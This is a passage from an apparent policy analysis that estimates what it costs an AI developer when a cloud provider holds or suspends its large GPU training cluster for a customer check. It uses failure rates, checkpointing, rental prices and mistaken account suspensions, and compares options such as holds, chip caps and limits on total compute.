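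2. The chips sit idle until the provider finishes the check.
3. Once the provider restores access, the company has to restart the machines, reconnect them and load the checkpoint before training can continue.
4. If the provider has given the chips to another customer in the meantime, the company has to find new ones.

A suspension also defeats some of the usual protections against failure. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-chip run whose developers kept four spare machines to replace faulty ones, and *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes software that swaps in a spare automatically. But a suspended customer loses its spares too. It also loses any checkpoints kept in the machines' memory for faster recovery, so it has to resume from the last copy in storage.

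*MoFa* (2025) models how long training takes and distinguishes between restarting one process, a group of processes and the whole job. A customer whose entire cluster goes offline has to restart the whole job, which is the slowest of the three.

### How often training jobs already stop

Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during a 54-day period, or one every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the job. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

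Even so, Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. If that figure holds for the 54 days, Meta lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. Software handled almost all of the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

Failure rates vary a lot between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, reports a much lower rate on a newer system. A job training a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 B200s in late 2025 stopped unexpectedly 23 times, about once every 56 hours.

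Each of those stops destroyed an average of 0.98 hours of work. Loading the checkpoint and the training data then took another 33 minutes. The median downtime between training sessions was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when staff did, although the 1.9-hour figure comes from only four cases. One manual recovery took 53 hours. Lablup attributes the longest delays to failures at night or on weekends.

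Restarting can take longer on bigger clusters. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that setting up communication between 2,048 chips can take 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes). A restart can also fail. Only 13 of the 104 sessions that staff started by hand on Lablup's cluster reached training, and one job failed 30 times in a row after running normally for 25 hours. So even if a provider ends a hold on schedule, the customer may not be training again an hour later.

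### How much work an unannounced stop destroys

Developers have to choose how often to save. Frequent checkpoints interrupt training more, while infrequent ones mean repeating more work after a failure. Lablup uses a standard formula for the best interval:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

On the developers' cluster, saving took about 18 seconds during the main phase of training. With 56.2 hours between failures, the best interval between saves would have been 45 minutes. The developers saved every two hours and 13 minutes, so they lost almost an hour of work with each failure.

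With a failure every 2.8 hours, as in Meta's run, the same formula gives an interval of ten minutes between checkpoints if saving also takes 18 seconds. That saving time is plausible, since *TierCheck* (2026) measured between 11.5 and 20 seconds for three existing systems, using models with 40 billion parameters. A well-run job on 16,000 chips should therefore lose about five minutes of work in an unannounced stop. The estimates below more cautiously assume a checkpoint every 30 minutes.

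### What a three-day hold costs

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price at $2.95 an hour in late November. At that price, our company pays $47,200 an hour for its 16,000 chips, and about $207 million for the 183-day run.

The table shows the cost of an unannounced 72-hour hold, assuming that the customer pays for idle chips and needs an hour to restart.

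| | 1,024 H100s | 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 15 minutes of work | $755 | $11,800 |
| 72 hours of idle chips | $217,000 | $3.40 million |
| One hour to restart | $3,000 | $47,200 |
| Total | $221,000 | $3.46 million |

Idle time accounts for 98% of the total. The total also depends on the hourly price of H100s. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals at specialist providers stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists AWS's new price for reserved H100s as $5.97, which would roughly double all the costs in the table.

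Advance notice would save very little money in this example. If the company could save a checkpoint just before the hold began, it would avoid repeating $11,800 of work but still lose about $3.45 million. Notice saves a much larger share of the loss when the interruption is short. If a provider stopped the job by mistake and restored access after ten minutes, the company would lose ten minutes sitting idle, an hour restarting and 15 minutes repeating work. Notice would save those last 15 minutes, or 18% of the total.

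A rule that required notice but didn't limit how long the check could take would protect honest customers from only the smallest part of the cost of an interruption.

### When the customer loses its slot

A customer with reserved chips should get them back after a hold, but its reservation may still end on the original date. If our company has reserved exactly 183 days and loses three to a hold, it will have completed only about 98% of its training when the reservation ends. It will then need three more days on the same cluster, which the provider may already have promised to another customer.

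A customer whose contract ends during the hold is worse off. If the company loses its cluster halfway through the run and needs ten weeks to find another, a 72-hour hold delays its model by more than two months. If the new chips cost 15% more, the second half of the run will also cost an extra $15.5 million, over four times the cost of the hold.

A price increase of that size is realistic, since AWS raised its price for reserved H100s by 15% between August and October 2026. Finding the chips at all may be the bigger problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that AWS had sold most of its large committed capacity through 2027, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Practitioners who discussed his remarks also reported trouble getting ordinary machines on demand.

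On a shared research cluster, an interrupted training job can also have to queue before it restarts. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of Salamandra, a family of language models, began training on a new cluster before it opened to other users. Once it opened, each new job had to wait until enough machines were free, so after a hardware failure they had to wait in the queue again as well as spend time restarting.

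A rule could prevent most of this harm by requiring the provider to keep the customer's slot during a check and extend the reservation by the length of the hold. Extending it could be hard if another customer has booked the next day, so providers would need to leave some time free between their largest reservations or agree with the next customer in advance that its start date might move.

### Who pays for the idle chips

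Under ordinary reservation terms at AWS and Google, the customer pays for the interruption. In *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000*, Rojas (2026) calculates the cost of one unused eight-chip machine over a long weekend at AWS's on-demand rates.

These terms suit a customer who chooses to leave its chips idle. If a provider applied them to a hold, an honest company would pay $3.4 million for a three-day check that cleared it, and the provider would lose nothing by taking three more days.

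If the provider paid the idle cost, the company with 16,000 chips would lose only the $59,000 for repeated work and the restart. The provider would have a strong reason to finish the check quickly, but also a reason to avoid checking its largest customers or to clear them without looking closely. A regulator that moved the cost to providers would therefore have to audit some of their checks.

The provider might recover part of the loss by renting out the idle machines as spot capacity, which it can take back when the check ends. According to IntuitionLabs, Google's spot price for an eight-H100 machine in one US region is 57% of its on-demand price, while Azure's is about 18%. The provider would first have to preserve the suspended customer's data, and it might not find enough spot customers for 16,000 chips at short notice.

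A fair contract could divide the cost of a delay according to who caused it. The provider would stop charging once the customer had supplied every document on a fixed list, so a customer who took two weeks to name its owners would pay for those two weeks.

Providers already take care not to interrupt large customers unnecessarily. If AWS detects a fault in one of its reserved UltraServers (linked machines with up to 72 chips), it notifies the customer but generally leaves the machine running. The customer can keep using it or stop work and request a repair. A contract could similarly let the customer choose when to pause for an enhanced check, up to a fixed deadline.

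### Accounts suspended by mistake

Automated enforcement has already cut off legitimate cloud customers. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts software for more than three million users. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that the suspension was part of an automated action affecting many accounts, and that Google didn't contact individual customers first. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Google acted after detecting suspicious activity.

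Railway regained access to its account 19 minutes after its first alarm, but its machines were still off and its disks were unavailable. The last disks came back after another hour and 25 minutes. The first machines began to recover three hours after Google restored the account. The full outage lasted about eight hours, partly because Railway's design let the failure spread to machines it ran elsewhere.

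Railway wasn't training a model, but the slow recovery would affect a training customer too. Our company would lose $15,000 in idle time if its 16,000 chips came back after 19 minutes. If they took as long to come back as Railway's first machines did, it would lose $157,000, and it would still have to load its checkpoint. A provider that wants to hold a customer's job should therefore block new work but leave the disks and network running, where it can do so safely.

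Suspensions can also stop customers from showing that they did nothing wrong. Google suspended SSLMate, which manages security certificates for websites, three times, according to Boing Boing (2025). During the first suspension, its founder couldn't access information that Google's support staff needed from him. In an earlier case, Google gave the start-up CareSet three days to fix or explain unusual network traffic, according to Fortune (2016). CareSet's staff found the warning unclear and couldn't open the link to the suggested remedy, and Google then shut CareSet down.

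These companies would have been better off if Google had suspended only the affected service and let them keep reading their records and contacting support. A cloud provider could similarly stop an AI customer's chips but leave the account open for messages and documents. It might also have to block model downloads, since an unverified customer could otherwise copy the latest checkpoint.

Storing a checkpoint with a second provider protects an honest customer from a longer suspension or a more serious mistake. In 2024, for example, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*, 2024). But a dishonest customer can use that checkpoint to continue a suspended run elsewhere.

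We can't tell from a few well-publicised cases how often providers make these mistakes, but the cases do show that an automated alarm is weak grounds for stopping a job that costs $1.1 million a day. A person could review the alarm first in perhaps an hour, during which our company could complete only 0.02% of its run.

### Comparing the responses

The table compares what a provider could do during a ten-day check, assuming the customer pays $2.95 an hour for idle chips. The last two columns show how much of a 10^26 FLOP run a dishonest customer could complete after the check began.

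| Response | Cost to an honest customer with 16,000 H100s | Extra training, 16,000 H100s | Extra training, 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold while the customer waits for its cluster | None | 0% | 0% |
| Hold once the cluster is ready | $11.3 million | 0% | 0% |
| Cap at 2,000 chips once the cluster is ready | $9.9 million | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Cap at the present number of chips, with the run at full size | None | 5.5% | 34% |
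| Pause at a checkpoint after a day's notice | $10.2 million | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Continue and report | None | 5.5% | 34% |

A hold during the wait for the cluster is the best of these options because it denies compute to a dishonest customer without setting back an honest one. It requires a check triggered by the capacity a customer orders.

Capping a customer at its current number of chips works well while that number is still small, but once a run has reached full size, the cap lets it continue unchanged.

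A pause gives a dishonest customer little extra training, but a day's notice lets the customer copy its partly trained model and perhaps finish training it with another provider.

The provider may be able to stop a job without notice and still destroy little work. Lablup detected 523 checkpoints from bursts of data going to storage, without reading the data. A cloud provider that also supplied the storage could watch for a burst, wait for it to finish and then stop the chips, and the customer would lose only a few minutes of work. Lablup's measurements came from one job on a cluster it knew well, so a provider would have to test this on a range of customers first. Waiting ten minutes for a checkpoint might well have been compatible with California's SB 1047, which would have required operators to be able to shut down customers promptly.

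Power use is another reason to coordinate a stop. Meta found that when all the chips in a large job stop or start together, the data centre's power use can change by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the grid. Stopping 100,000 chips at once would cause a much larger change.

Letting the customer continue during a check is sensible when there is plenty of time left. If a usage alarm goes off halfway through the run on 16,000 H100s, even a 30-day check would finish with two months of training to go. Pausing for those 30 days would cost an honest company $34 million, while not pausing would let a dishonest one go from 50% of its planned compute to 66%. Whether to pause depends on how suspicious the provider is and how dangerous the model would be at 66%.

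Starting the check after training begins is much harder to justify on 100,000 H100s. If the provider let the job continue, the customer would finish in 15 days, halfway through the 30-day check. Pausing the cluster for 30 days would cost $212 million, slightly more than the entire training run. Both options are bad enough that the provider should finish the check before starting the cluster.

### Limiting chips or limiting total compute

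A cap on chips slows a run without ending it. With 4,000 H100s, our company would need two years to reach 10^26 FLOP instead of six months, but it would still reach that total if nobody finished the check. A cap on total compute ends the run when the customer reaches the limit, regardless of how many chips it has.

Reducing the number of chips during a job is also technically awkward. Most developers have to stop the job, change how it divides the work and restart it, which *LiveR* (2026) says causes minutes of downtime. *LiveR* and *ElasWave* (2025) present systems that can adjust while training continues. These would make a lower cap easier to apply, but the customer would still have idle chips. Halving our company's cluster for ten days would cost $5.7 million and let a dishonest customer complete another 2.7% of the run. The cost is about half that of stopping the whole cluster for ten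 days, and the extra training is half what the customer would complete if the whole cluster kept running.

Suppose an alarm triggers a ten-day check when a customer with 100,000 H100s is halfway through a 10^26 FLOP training run. The provider could cap the customer at 16,000 chips during the check. The other 84,000 would sit idle, at a cost of $59 million, and the customer would complete another 5.5% of the run. Or the provider could cap the job at 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and leave every chip running until then. The customer would reach that limit after about a week, and its chips would sit idle for less than three days, at a cost of $19 million. A dishonest customer would complete another 25% of the run but could not finish it without passing the check.

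On 16,000 chips, the same limit on total compute would give the provider 46 days before it had to stop the job, so even a difficult check would normally finish without interrupting an honest customer. The provider would need to measure utilization or set the limit cautiously. It should also tell every large customer about the limit when they sign the contract, so that an honest company knows how long it has to send its documents.
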